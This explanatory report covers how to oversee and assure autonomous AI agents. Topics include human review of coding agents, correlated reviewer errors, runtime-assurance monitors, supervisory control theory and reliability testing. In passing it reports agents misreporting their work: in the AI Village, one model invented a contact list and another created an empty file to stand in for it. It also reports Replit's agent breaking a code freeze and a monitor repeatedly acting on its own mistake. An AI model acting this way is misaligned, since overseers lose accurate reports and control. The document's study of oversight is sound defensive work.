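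Two of the framework's proposals would involve the person again at useful points. The first is that an agent should keep dividing a job until each piece has a result that someone can verify. The second is what Tomašev and colleagues call liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either take responsibility for everything further down the chain of delegation or stop and ask the person for new authority. Both seem sensible, but the framework has not been tested. Pieces that pass their own tests can also fail when combined, as the three drones over the landing pad did.

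### One operator and her reviewing agents

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. She could not have written the code alone, so she could not realistically supervise the work by reading all of it. She delegated much of the checking as well. The study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records.

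She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. One agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and another agent reviewed the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. She then tried the feature in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. She occasionally started new agents to audit larger parts of the project. For difficult decisions, she separately asked models from several companies the same question.

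Nothing entered production, and no lesson from one session became a lasting instruction for later ones, without her approval. The coding agents had no access to production data.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The serious failures happened where she depended on software to tell her what was going on:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
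- An audit stopped running and produced no failure message.
- A report worked out its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never run and 88 of the others pass, such a report shows 98% instead of 88%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The last failure was the most consequential because the monitor could act on its own mistake. Her control over releases did not protect against a repair program that was already running. The other three failures falsely reassured her, much as the missing alarms reassured operators in Ohio.

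She learned not to trust a test just because it passed, and recreated known faults on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside security references that nobody had used to build them, the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure. Because the study has no comparison group, it also can't show that the reviewing agents reduced defects. It does give good evidence of how checks fail, because project records document the incidents.

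### Whether more reviewers solve the problem

The obvious response to an unreliable reviewer is to add another. Suppose coding agents produce 200 changes a day, of which four are bad, and a reviewing agent catches 90% of the bad changes but also flags 5% of the good ones. The daily averages would be:

| Reviewers | Bad changes caught | Good changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.6 | 10 |
| Three with independent errors, any of which can flag a change | 4.0 | 28 |
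| Three with independent errors, two of which must agree | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Three that always make the same errors | 3.6 | 10 |

If any one reviewer can raise a flag, the operator gets 18 more false alarms a day, and the reviewers catch an average of fewer than one extra bad change every two days. Requiring two reviewers to agree is far better, but only if they make different mistakes. Three copies of one reviewer are no better than one and are probably worse, because the operator may find three matching verdicts more convincing.

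Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. *Risks and Controls* cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The study used test questions and didn't measure how often code reviewers miss the same fault, but it's a strong reason not to assume that reviewers' errors are independent. In the healthcare project, the routine reviewers came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that these reviewers may have shared its blind spots.

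Using models from different companies helps, but agents can also mislead each other through shared files. In mid-2025, while several agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a group that checks its beliefs only against its own files can still make this kind of mistake. One reviewer asking where the 93 names came from would have been more useful than several confirming that the file existed.

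Each added reviewer also gives the operator something else to judge. She has to know what it examined, whether it ran, and what she can conclude from its verdict. "Backup complete" might mean that a copy exists, or only that a program finished. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that the additional reviewers shifted part of the oversight problem instead of eliminating it. That seems right, but adding reviewers can still be worthwhile if someone checks these three things, because doing so takes less time than reading 20,000 lines of code.

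### When oversight lapses unnoticed

*Risks and Controls* uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can examine their work. Symptoms include reflexive approval, complacency and fading skill. These can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails, and the usual metrics may even improve, since a person who has stopped reading approves more changes per hour.

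When several agents share a job, the reasons for a decision may be scattered across their logs, so people may struggle to follow it even if each log is complete and clear. A company can test for this by asking reviewers to reconstruct from a finished job's logs what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened.

One way to test supervisors' attention is to slip known faults into the work and count how many they catch, on both busy and quiet days. The operator in the healthcare project checked her tests in much the same way.

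Testing reveals lapses in review but doesn't give reviewers more time, so *Risks and Controls* recommends limiting how much each person reviews. If an operator can properly examine 60 changes a day and the agents send her 200, the company can slow the agents down, hire more reviewers, or let software approve changes that are harmless and easy to reverse. Otherwise she will approve about 140 changes a day without examining them properly.

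## Software that keeps the agent within limits

Software can enforce some limits without depending on a supervisor's attention, and only software can react in time to the fastest dangers. If a drone is flying toward a tower at ten metres per second and the operator takes three seconds to notice and press "stop", the drone covers 30 metres before it starts to brake. An onboard program can start braking in half a second, after five metres.

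*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot fainted in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. During the third call, a system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

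The instructor had seen the danger and knew what to do. But the only person who could move the controls was unconscious, so closer supervision would not have helped.

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller during operation and switches to a fallback before the machine crosses a limit. The untrusted controller can be a program or, as in Auto GCAS, a person.

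### The Simplex design

It is very hard to prove that a complex planner will never steer a drone into a wall. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a way around this problem called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The company runs the fast program but only lets it rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any. A simple check then goes through the list once to test whether it is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it, so the result is always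 correct and usually fast.

A drone can't wait for the result in this way, because by then it may have hit the wall. Simplex instead checks whether the drone could still recover after carrying out a command. If the monitor runs ten times a second, each round goes like this:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as flying on at ten metres per second.
2. The monitor calculates the position and speed the drone would have after following that command for a tenth of a second.
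3. It calculates whether the fallback, which is to brake as hard as possible and then hover, would still stop the drone short of the wall.
4. If it would, the drone carries out the command. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.
5. The planner gets control back when a release condition holds, for instance when the drone is hovering and has a clear path.

This keeps the drone safe as long as it starts somewhere the fallback works. Every command that passes the check leaves the drone in another such place, so the fallback will still work when a command fails the check. Because this reasoning doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its commands, the company can replace the planner without proving safety again. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

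The monitor has to switch well before the drone reaches the wall. Let *v* be the drone's speed, *t* the delay before it starts to brake, and *b* its braking rate. It covers a distance *vt* during the delay. Braking then takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*b*). At ten metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², the switching distance is

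*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres.

At 14 metres from the wall, the drone hasn't touched anything, but it can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to test whether the drone can still stop, which is stricter than testing whether it has broken a limit. To stay five metres from the wall, the drone must switch to braking at 20 metres. The braking part of the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 20 metres per second the drone needs 50 metres just to avoid the wall.

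The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second, simpler controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha described the design in 2008. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions the simpler one could handle.

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. The code freeze that Replit's agent broke would not have met the first requirement, because it was only text in the agent's own conversation.

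Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's 2001 article of the same name, adds that building several different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core matters more. This is also a reason to prefer one simple, verified check over another reviewing agent, at least where such a check is possible.

### Changing an action as little as possible

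A Simplex monitor can only accept the command or replace it. If the drone drifts slightly too close while circling a tower, the fallback stops it altogether and interrupts the photography. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a filter that changes the command only as much as safety requires.

The filter needs a measure of how much room is left. For the drone, this can be the distance that would remain if it braked as hard as possible now:

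*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

where *d* is the distance to the wall and *v* is the speed toward it. To keep the arithmetic short, this version ignores the half-second delay. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

The left side is the rate at which the spare distance changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When the spare distance is large, the drone may use it up quickly. As it shrinks, the drone has to use it up more slowly, and when none is left the drone may not use any more, so the spare distance never falls below zero.

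If *u* is the drone's acceleration toward the wall, working out the left side turns the condition into

*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

Suppose α is 1 per second and the planner asks the drone, already flying at ten metres per second, to speed up by 2 m/s². The filter sends the permitted command closest to that request:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Highest permitted acceleration | Command the filter sends |
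|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | Speed up by 2 m/s², as requested |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | Hold the present speed |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

Each row is a separate case, since a drone that braked at 15 metres would be slower by the time it reached 10. Doubling α would let the drone hold its speed until 15 metres, but it would then have to brake more sharply. The condition limits only movement toward the wall, so the drone can keep circling the tower and taking photographs.

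The hard part is choosing *h*. Distance alone doesn't work, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only later, so the condition would contain no command for the filter to adjust. Engineers also have to make sure that some permitted command always exists. For a complicated machine they often can't find a formula that guarantees this, so the computer simulates the fallback during operation instead. This takes more computing power, and the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

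When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle accelerating toward a wall, the Simplex versions switched suddenly from full acceleration to full braking. The filters intervened more gradually and left slightly more room. A Simplex system can also chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. The drone brakes until it is just safe, the planner takes over and speeds up, and the fallback brakes again. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in charge until the release condition holds. The filters mostly avoid chatter because they respond more smoothly, but they require more computation.

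*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also simulates one spacecraft approaching another. The approaching craft can't simply stop, so its fallback is to enter a path that stays at least half a kilometre from the other craft without further thrust. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) splits control in the same way, with a main controller built for performance and a separate filter that intervenes only to keep the craft safe.

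### When the safeguard steps in too often

Operators may turn off a safeguard that intervenes needlessly, and so lose its protection. The engineers behind Auto GCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. This order makes sense because pilots could turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make them do so.

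In a 1995 study of when an automatic recovery would feel necessary, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can choose a smaller safety margin for low flying.

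Uber's test car and Auto GCAS were both designed to wait before acting, to avoid false alarms. The car waited one second without calculating whether it had that time to spare, and in Tempe the wait used up time it needed for braking. Auto GCAS calculates how long it can wait and still recover the aircraft, and acts before that time runs out.

### Events that software can and cannot block

Limits on distance and braking rate suit a moving machine, but many limits concern the order of events. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded a second body of theory for these, also called supervisory control, in which the supervisor is a program rather than a person. The program tracks the sequence of events and blocks those that would break a specification, while leaving the agent as free as possible.

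Software that keeps an agent within limits can block only some events. A drone's decision to cross a car park is controllable, because the software can refuse the command. A person walking into the car park and a gust of wind are uncontrollable events.

Let *L* be the set of complete runs the agent could produce, and *K* the runs that the software supervisor would allow. Let pre(*K*) contain every beginning of a run in *K*, including the whole run, and define pre(*L*) in the same way. The supervisor can enforce *K* only if, for every sequence *s* and every uncontrollable event *e*,

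if *s* is in pre(*K*) and *se* is in pre(*L*), then *se* is in pre(*K*).

Here *se* means *s* followed by *e*. Under the controllability condition, if the software has allowed something to begin, it must also accept anything uncontrollable that could happen next.

Suppose the drone has to reach the third tower. It can go round the car park or cross it, and it can first close the gate by radio. The car park is empty now, and nobody can enter while the gate is closed. The specification is that the drone must never fly over a person. There are five possible runs:

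| Run | Meets the specification | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Go round | Yes | Yes |
| Close the gate, go round | Yes | Yes |
| Close the gate, cross | Yes | Yes |
| Cross | Yes | No |
| Cross, person enters | No | No |

The fourth run does no harm, but the supervisor must still block the drone from crossing with the gate open, because once the drone starts to cross, nothing can stop a person from entering and turning the fourth run into the fifth. The first three runs satisfy the condition. Adding the fourth would break the condition and adding the fifth would break the specification, so the first three are the largest set of runs the supervisor can allow.

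There is always a single largest set of runs that satisfies the condition. Combining two such sets gives another, because if an uncontrollable event can follow a run in one of them, the extended run is already in that set. But the largest set may be empty. Without the gate or the way round, for example, the software would have to keep the drone from setting out at all.

An approval gate that checks actions one at a time could miss this problem, because crossing an empty car park seems harmless. The software supervisor checks what might follow an action but not how likely it is, so it would block the crossing at three on a Sunday morning just as it would at lunchtime. This is sensible for a limit that must never be broken but too strict for a minor one, where weighing probabilities and consequences would usually give a better answer.

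### Supervising at two levels of detail

The method is hard to apply to large systems because the number of possible combinations of states multiplies with each added component. If one drone can be in six states, ten drones can be in about 60 million combinations of states. Engineers call this state explosion. A simpler model with only two states per drone would have 1,024 combinations, but engineers would then need some assurance that an action blocked in the simple model can also be blocked in the detailed one.

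*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) works out when this is so. Its example is an express parcel going from a warehouse to a café. The detailed model contains individual roads, unloading, getting a signature, and two kinds of delay, from bad weather and from road maintenance. The simple model contains only routes, delivery and delay. The specification requires that the parcel arrive and never be delayed.

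Delays can happen at only one junction, and the software can't block them, so the high-level supervisor rules out the route that leads there. It then works out the details of the remaining route, where the agent may take either of two roads on the last stretch. This saves work because the supervisor never has to examine the roads on the forbidden route.

This works only if the two models match on what the software can block. Suppose a drone asks a control tower for permission to take off, and the simple model lists "get permission" and "get a refusal" as two actions that the software can block separately. Both start with the same request, and the tower decides which one happens. The software can block the request but not just one of the answers, so the simple model would overstate the software's control.

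Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if the models agree in this respect, and the simple model is a faithful summary of the detailed one, the two-level method allows exactly the same runs as a supervisor that searches all the details at once. They expect the two-level method to be much easier to compute, which seems very likely, although they report no timings.

The theory's main weakness for a working agent is that it mostly assumes complete information about the situation at the start. It still works with some facts missing if the same high-level supervisor would be right whatever those facts are. Banihashemi and colleagues left it to later work to handle agents that learn important facts along the way, such as a drone that discovers a crane halfway through its flight.

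### GURU

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents from the company MSBAI for engineering and operations where mistakes can be dangerous or expensive. The system checks actions as they come up, using the latest information. Learned models propose and rank actions, and a rules engine checks each important one against hard limits before it can take effect. A trusted method for the task, usually a physics calculation, then makes the final decision.

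In this design, language models only translate what a person wants into structured records and help people review evidence. The records include units and permitted ranges, so the rules engine can catch a value that is out of range or in the wrong unit. If an action breaks a rule, the engine blocks it, lowers its ranking, starts a fallback or refers it to a person, however highly a learned model scores the action.

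Grosvenor and colleagues tried this division of labour on very different jobs:

| Application | What makes the decision | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating airflow around aircraft | The flow solver and checks on the grid | 74 of 100 simulations converged, compared with under 1% for the earlier workflow | Measured |
| Operating visualisation software | Running the commands and scoring the outcome | Success rose from 54.7% to 74.7% of attempts | Measured on a small development test |
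| Screening satellites for collisions | Orbital physics | A score of 0.628 out of 1 for identifying serious risks | Measured, but the final ranking of alerts is still only a design |
| Keeping aircraft away from falling debris | NASA software for avoiding other aircraft | Eight alternative routes for the 21 flights that crossed the modelled debris | Replay of a real event, plus invented encounters |
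| Directing teams of aircraft | Rules about which tactics are allowed | Missions succeeded in 69.5% of runs, up from 56.1% | Simulation |
| Controlling a small nuclear reactor | Validated physics | Physics code matched published benchmarks | Control system still a research target |

The airflow result is the strongest, and it was obtained on aircraft shapes that were new to the system. A simulation converges when its calculation settles on a stable answer. Much of the improvement came from a better program for building the grid, which raised the convergence rate to 39% with random settings. Choosing the settings with learned models raised it to 74%. In one earlier case, a simulation failed after a learned model had given it a 90% chance of success. The solver exposed the mistake, which is its role in the design.

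An earlier test measured how much the rules contributed to the share of an aircraft's surface where the grid was fine enough near the skin. Switching off the rules lowered this share from 98% to 85%. Switching off two of the learned parts, one at a time, lowered it by 23 and 18 percentage points, so both the rules and the learned parts mattered. The test used an older grid generator, and nobody has repeated it on the current one.

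On satellite collisions, GURU's model scored about the same as a fully trained language model, which scored 0.622. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the result supports the claim that the design loses no accuracy on this task, but not that it is more accurate.

These results give good evidence that learned proposals and independent checks work well together, but much less evidence about safety. A failed airflow simulation only wastes computer time. In the applications where people could be hurt, the decisive check is either untested in operation or not yet built. For the reactor, the plan is to run about 100 variations of each control action through validated physics models before carrying it out, but so far there is only a simplified simulation of the controller.

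The results from the aircraft teams show why limits should be separate from scores. Between two stages of training, the share of simulated missions with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9% while the success rate improved. The controller weighed distance between aircraft against other factors, so it could accept more risk of collision to reach the target. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that keeping aircraft apart has to become a hard constraint with an independent check.

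In one invented encounter from the debris test, the NASA software turned the aircraft but still let it come closer to the fragments than the limits allowed. A planner that looked further ahead avoided the fragments, but it was given the exact path of every one. Engineers had developed the NASA software to keep aircraft apart, and a component that can be trusted in its original job may need new testing before it is used for another.

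### What the protection depends on

The Simplex proof applies to a model of the drone, and the real drone may behave differently. Suppose a tailwind reduces its braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s². The monitor still switches at 15 metres, but the drone now needs 17.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Engineers can set the switching distance for the worst braking they expect, but this leaves the drone less room to work. If they allow for braking of only 2.5 m/s², the monitor must switch 25 metres from the wall.

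The monitor also protects only against hazards that appear in its data, so it would allow a flight into a cable that the sensor had missed. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data, so it depends on those data being accurate and on the aircraft's instruments working. Because a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground, its designers made it stay inactive when a system it relies on has failed. That is the right choice, but it leaves the pilot unprotected while the fault lasts.

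A fallback can also be dangerous in the wrong place. For example, a car that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train. Two fallbacks can conflict too. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. If separate programs handle the two dangers, the aircraft may climb first and cross the boundary. A single program that handles both could make the aircraft turn back as it climbs, but it would cost much more and take longer to develop.

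Finally, software can enforce only the rules that somebody wrote. A rule that blocks commands to delete a database won't stop an agent from overwriting every record with blanks. Checking the result is better, for instance by requiring that the old records still exist somewhere, but someone has to think of that. Other harms are harder to write rules against. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would have passed checks on units, ranges and permitted values, because the form was filled in correctly and only the story in it was untrue.

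## What reliability is required and how it is shown

Some of an agent's errors will get past both the operator and the software. Before a company hands over control, it has to decide how often it can accept such an error, and then find evidence that the true rate is lower.

### Safety and reliability

A system is safe if it does no unacceptable harm, and reliable if it does its task as intended. These usually go together, but a drone meant to take photographs is safe and unreliable if it never takes off. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues give a similar example from air traffic control, where software could keep aircraft apart by grounding them all. They recommend that regulators also specify how much traffic the system must handle and how long an aircraft may wait to take off.

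A drone can also do harm by following its instructions. Suppose a motor fails while the drone is over the staff car park at lunchtime, and the only empty ground within reach is a field outside the site fence, where its instructions forbid it to go. Fisher and colleagues argue that in such a case it is better to warn air traffic control and cross the boundary than to crash among people.

Nor do reliable parts guarantee a safe whole, as the three drones that kept one another from landing showed.

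The acceptable rate of dangerous errors depends on the harm they could do. For its highest-risk class of light drones, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed limiting the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in 100 million. In 2024, several commenters on the proposal questioned the reasons for such strict figures. Any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but without one nobody can tell whether the evidence is good enough. The power station might accept one unhandled dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours over a fenced site, but it would be unlikely to accept that rate over a busy street.

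### From hazards to requirements

A target rate doesn't tell engineers what to build. For that they need to know how an accident could happen, including accidents in which no component fails. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes a method that covers these, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control and has four steps:

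1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the drone, one loss is an injury, and one hazard is flying too close to the concrete to stop.
2. Draw the control loops. The operator directs the drone's planner through the tablet, the planner directs the flight computer, and the flight computer drives the motors.
3. List the control actions in each loop and find when each would be unsafe.
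4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which applies STPA to electric aircraft, explains that each controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. The operator's is her idea of where the drone is and what it is doing, and the flight computer's is a set of stored values.

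Almost all control actions are unsafe only in some situations, since designers would have left out any that were always unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) gives four ways an action can become unsafe. For example, a drone operator might give the "stop" command when the drone is in the path of a crane's load, fail to give it as the drone drifts toward a tower, give it too late, or release it before the drone has stopped.

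The analysis can produce requirements for every part of the arrangement:

| Part | What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It starts across the car park although its records show a person there. | Check the records immediately before each leg, and hover if they show anyone on the route. |
| Operator | She gives the "stop" command too late because she is answering email. | Do no other work while the drone is within 20 metres of the concrete. |
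| Interface | The tablet shows a position that is three seconds old. | Show how old the position is, and remove it after one second. |
| Fallback | The drone turns for home too late to land with a quarter of its battery left. | Turn back while the battery still covers the flight home plus that quarter. |

In the interface example, a drone approaching the tower at two metres per second looks ten metres away when it is four metres away. Even if the operator is fully attentive and the software has followed every instruction, her process model is wrong.

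*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds a second kind of scenario, in which the controller gives the right command but it has no effect. Suppose she presses "stop" in time but the link is down. She had originally instructed the drone to return if the link failed for 30 seconds, so at two metres per second it would travel 60 metres before turning back. A better rule is to hover as soon as the link fails and fly home if the link is still down after 30 seconds.

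The 2022 analysis includes an optional last step in which engineers decide which requirements they can realistically meet. It looks doubtful that the operator can meet the requirement in the table, because people are bad at watching a screen on which little happens. Having an onboard program do the braking would be safer.

Engineers can still overlook things that no human would need to be told. Fisher and colleagues suggest studying how regulators license people for the same job and listing what the regulators assume without stating. For example, no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a pilot would notice if one came off, but software can detect the loss only if someone has given it a way to do so. Such a list might have revealed the assumption behind the false tip in Philadelphia.

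### The combined failure rate

STPA shows how errors could happen but not how often. Suppose the drone makes one hazardous error per 1,000 flight hours, and the operator catches 90% of them in time to prevent harm. The remaining 10% amount to one unhandled error per 10,000 hours. If she catches only half, there is one per 2,000 hours. With an error rate λ and a catch rate *c*,

unhandled rate = λ(1 − *c*).

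A small drop in a high catch rate greatly increases the share of errors that go unhandled. If the operator's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, she misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, which doubles the number left unhandled.

The formula is correct as arithmetic, but it tempts people to measure the two numbers separately and assume that neither affects the other. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that operators pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, and are less prepared to step in. A better agent can therefore lower the catch rate:

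| Agent's hazardous errors | Catch rate | Unhandled errors |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 90% | One per 10,000 hours |
| One per 5,000 hours | 50% | One per 10,000 hours |
| One per 10,000 hours | 50% | One per 20,000 hours |

In the second row, the drone is five times more reliable, but the number of unhandled errors stays the same. In the third, a tenfold improvement only halves that number. These catch rates are invented, and operators may not always get this much worse at catching errors, but a company that upgrades its agent needs to measure the catch rate again.

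The catch rate also depends on which errors the agent makes. Suppose the operator catches 90% of errors in clear weather and 30% in fog, when she can't see the drone. If half of the drone's errors happen in fog, she catches 60% overall, and one error gets through every 2,500 hours. A company that had tested her only in clear weather would expect one every 10,000 hours.

Shared equipment causes the same problem. Suppose an onboard monitor is added that also misses 10% of errors. If its misses are independent of the operator's, only 1% of errors get past both, or one per 100,000 hours. But if 5% of the drone's errors come from a faulty position sensor that misleads both the operator and the monitor, all of those get through, and the rate rises to about one per 17,000 hours.

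Finally, the operator can also make errors. If her needless takeovers cause one dangerous situation per 20,000 hours, the total rises from the original one per 10,000 hours to about one per 6,700.

### How much testing is enough

The obvious way around these assumptions is to test the drone and its operator together and count the failures. Suppose failures come at random at a constant rate *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, testers need this probability to be at most 5%, so that a system as bad as *r* would very probably have failed during the test. That gives

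*T* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

To support a claim that drones fail less than once per 10,000 hours, a fleet needs to fly about 30,000 hours without a failure. Ten drones each flying eight hours a day would take just over a year to do this. If one failure occurs, the total required rises to about 47,000 hours.

The CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, sets minimum test times that match this rule, at 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 hours without failure for four rising levels of risk. Longer tests soon become impractical. If EASA's limit of one in 100 million is a rate per flight hour, as aviation limits usually are, showing it by testing alone would take 300 million hours.

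To have a good chance of passing, a drone also has to be much more reliable than the requirement. One that averages exactly one failure per 10,000 hours has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 hours without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues described the mileage needed to show very low accident rates as infeasible. To support a claim of less than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Fleets have grown since 2019, and Waymo's cars could cover that distance in about 17 months at their present mileage. But the calculation assumes that the software and the roads stay the same throughout.

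After a design change, the CAA expects an analysis of whether the earlier hours still count, and the company may have to repeat some or all of them. If the ten drones get new software every 30 days and no earlier hours count, each version collects 2,400 hours, which supports a claimed failure rate no lower than one per 800 hours. Discarding all earlier hours after a minor fix is too strict, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods for carrying some evidence over. These methods require good reasons to believe that the change was an improvement. An agent that keeps a memory can also change without any update, so its test results may go out of date while the version number stays the same.

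**Rare events.** If a crane stands near the towers one day in 200, only about 150 of the 30,000 test hours will include it. That is enough to show only that the system fails no more than once per 50 hours with a crane present. The overall figure may still be right, but the failure rate could be much higher on days with a crane. Testers can create some rare events on purpose. The CAA calls for induced failure tests where ordinary flights don't provide enough evidence, for instance about systems that work only after something else has failed. About 300 successful trials in a row would support the claim that a fallback fails less than once in 100 uses.

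Flight hours logged in summer give little evidence of how reliably a drone flies with icy propellers. The CAA lets an operator who has flown 3,000 hours without losing control apply to fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, instead of 500, if the operating conditions stay the same. Expanding those conditions requires more testing or analysis.

The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a car that makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four errors", engineers can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. They show that even people who try to use such data cautiously can end up dangerously optimistic. Classifying the errors is also difficult, because an intervention changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, engineers have to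 work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

Evidence gathered before testing can reduce the test hours needed. Suppose the drone either fails once per 100,000 hours or has a hidden flaw that makes it fail once per 5,000. If engineers start with even odds, they need about 15,500 hours without a failure to be 95% sure that it doesn't have the flaw. If they are already 90% sure, they need about 3,900. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version of this reasoning, conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids assuming more than the assessor can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) likewise found substantial advantages where the design gives strong grounds to expect safety before road testing begins. However, an engineer who starts out 90% sure without good reason will stop testing too early.

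### Proving what an agent will choose

One way to show reliability is formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a system against a precise specification. The CAA recommends it, among other methods, for software that can't be tested properly through flight hours. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies it to agents that store beliefs, goals and plans separately.

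Ideally, engineers would prove that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". That would require an accurate model of the weather, the cranes and the people on the site. Dennis and colleagues prove something narrower:

□**B**¬bad,

where **B** means "the agent believes". In practice, they show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe.

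In model checking, a program explores every possible run of the agent. It first lists the kinds of information that can arrive from outside, then tries every combination of them. For a drone, these might include a person on the route, an obstacle ahead, a low battery and a lost link. The program does not have to predict when people will walk across a car park, because at every step it checks both the case where a person appears and the case where no one does.

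Suppose the drone commits to crossing the car park, pauses to answer a message from the operator, and receives a report that someone has walked into it. The drone updates its records but resumes the old plan without rechecking them. This sequence might never occur in 30,000 hours of flying, but the checker would find it and print the steps that led there. The engineers could then add a check before each leg and run the proof again.

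The proof leaves two things to be shown separately. It holds whether or not the agent's beliefs are true, so a drone that fails to detect a person can fly over her without violating the property. It also doesn't establish that the drone goes where its planner sends it, which needs a separate analysis of the flight controls. Engineers can state both as assumptions and conclude that if the camera detects everyone on the route and the flight computer keeps the drone on its path, the drone never flies over anyone. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage to have these assumptions stated openly instead of hidden in a model of the world. They are right, because each assumption can then be tested separately. If the camera misses one person in 1,000, everybody knows which part of the conclusion fails.

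Researchers have applied the method to a search-and-rescue robot, satellites and a car's cruise control. Where possible, they check the agent's actual program, which is slower than checking a simplified model but avoids the risk that the model differs from the program.

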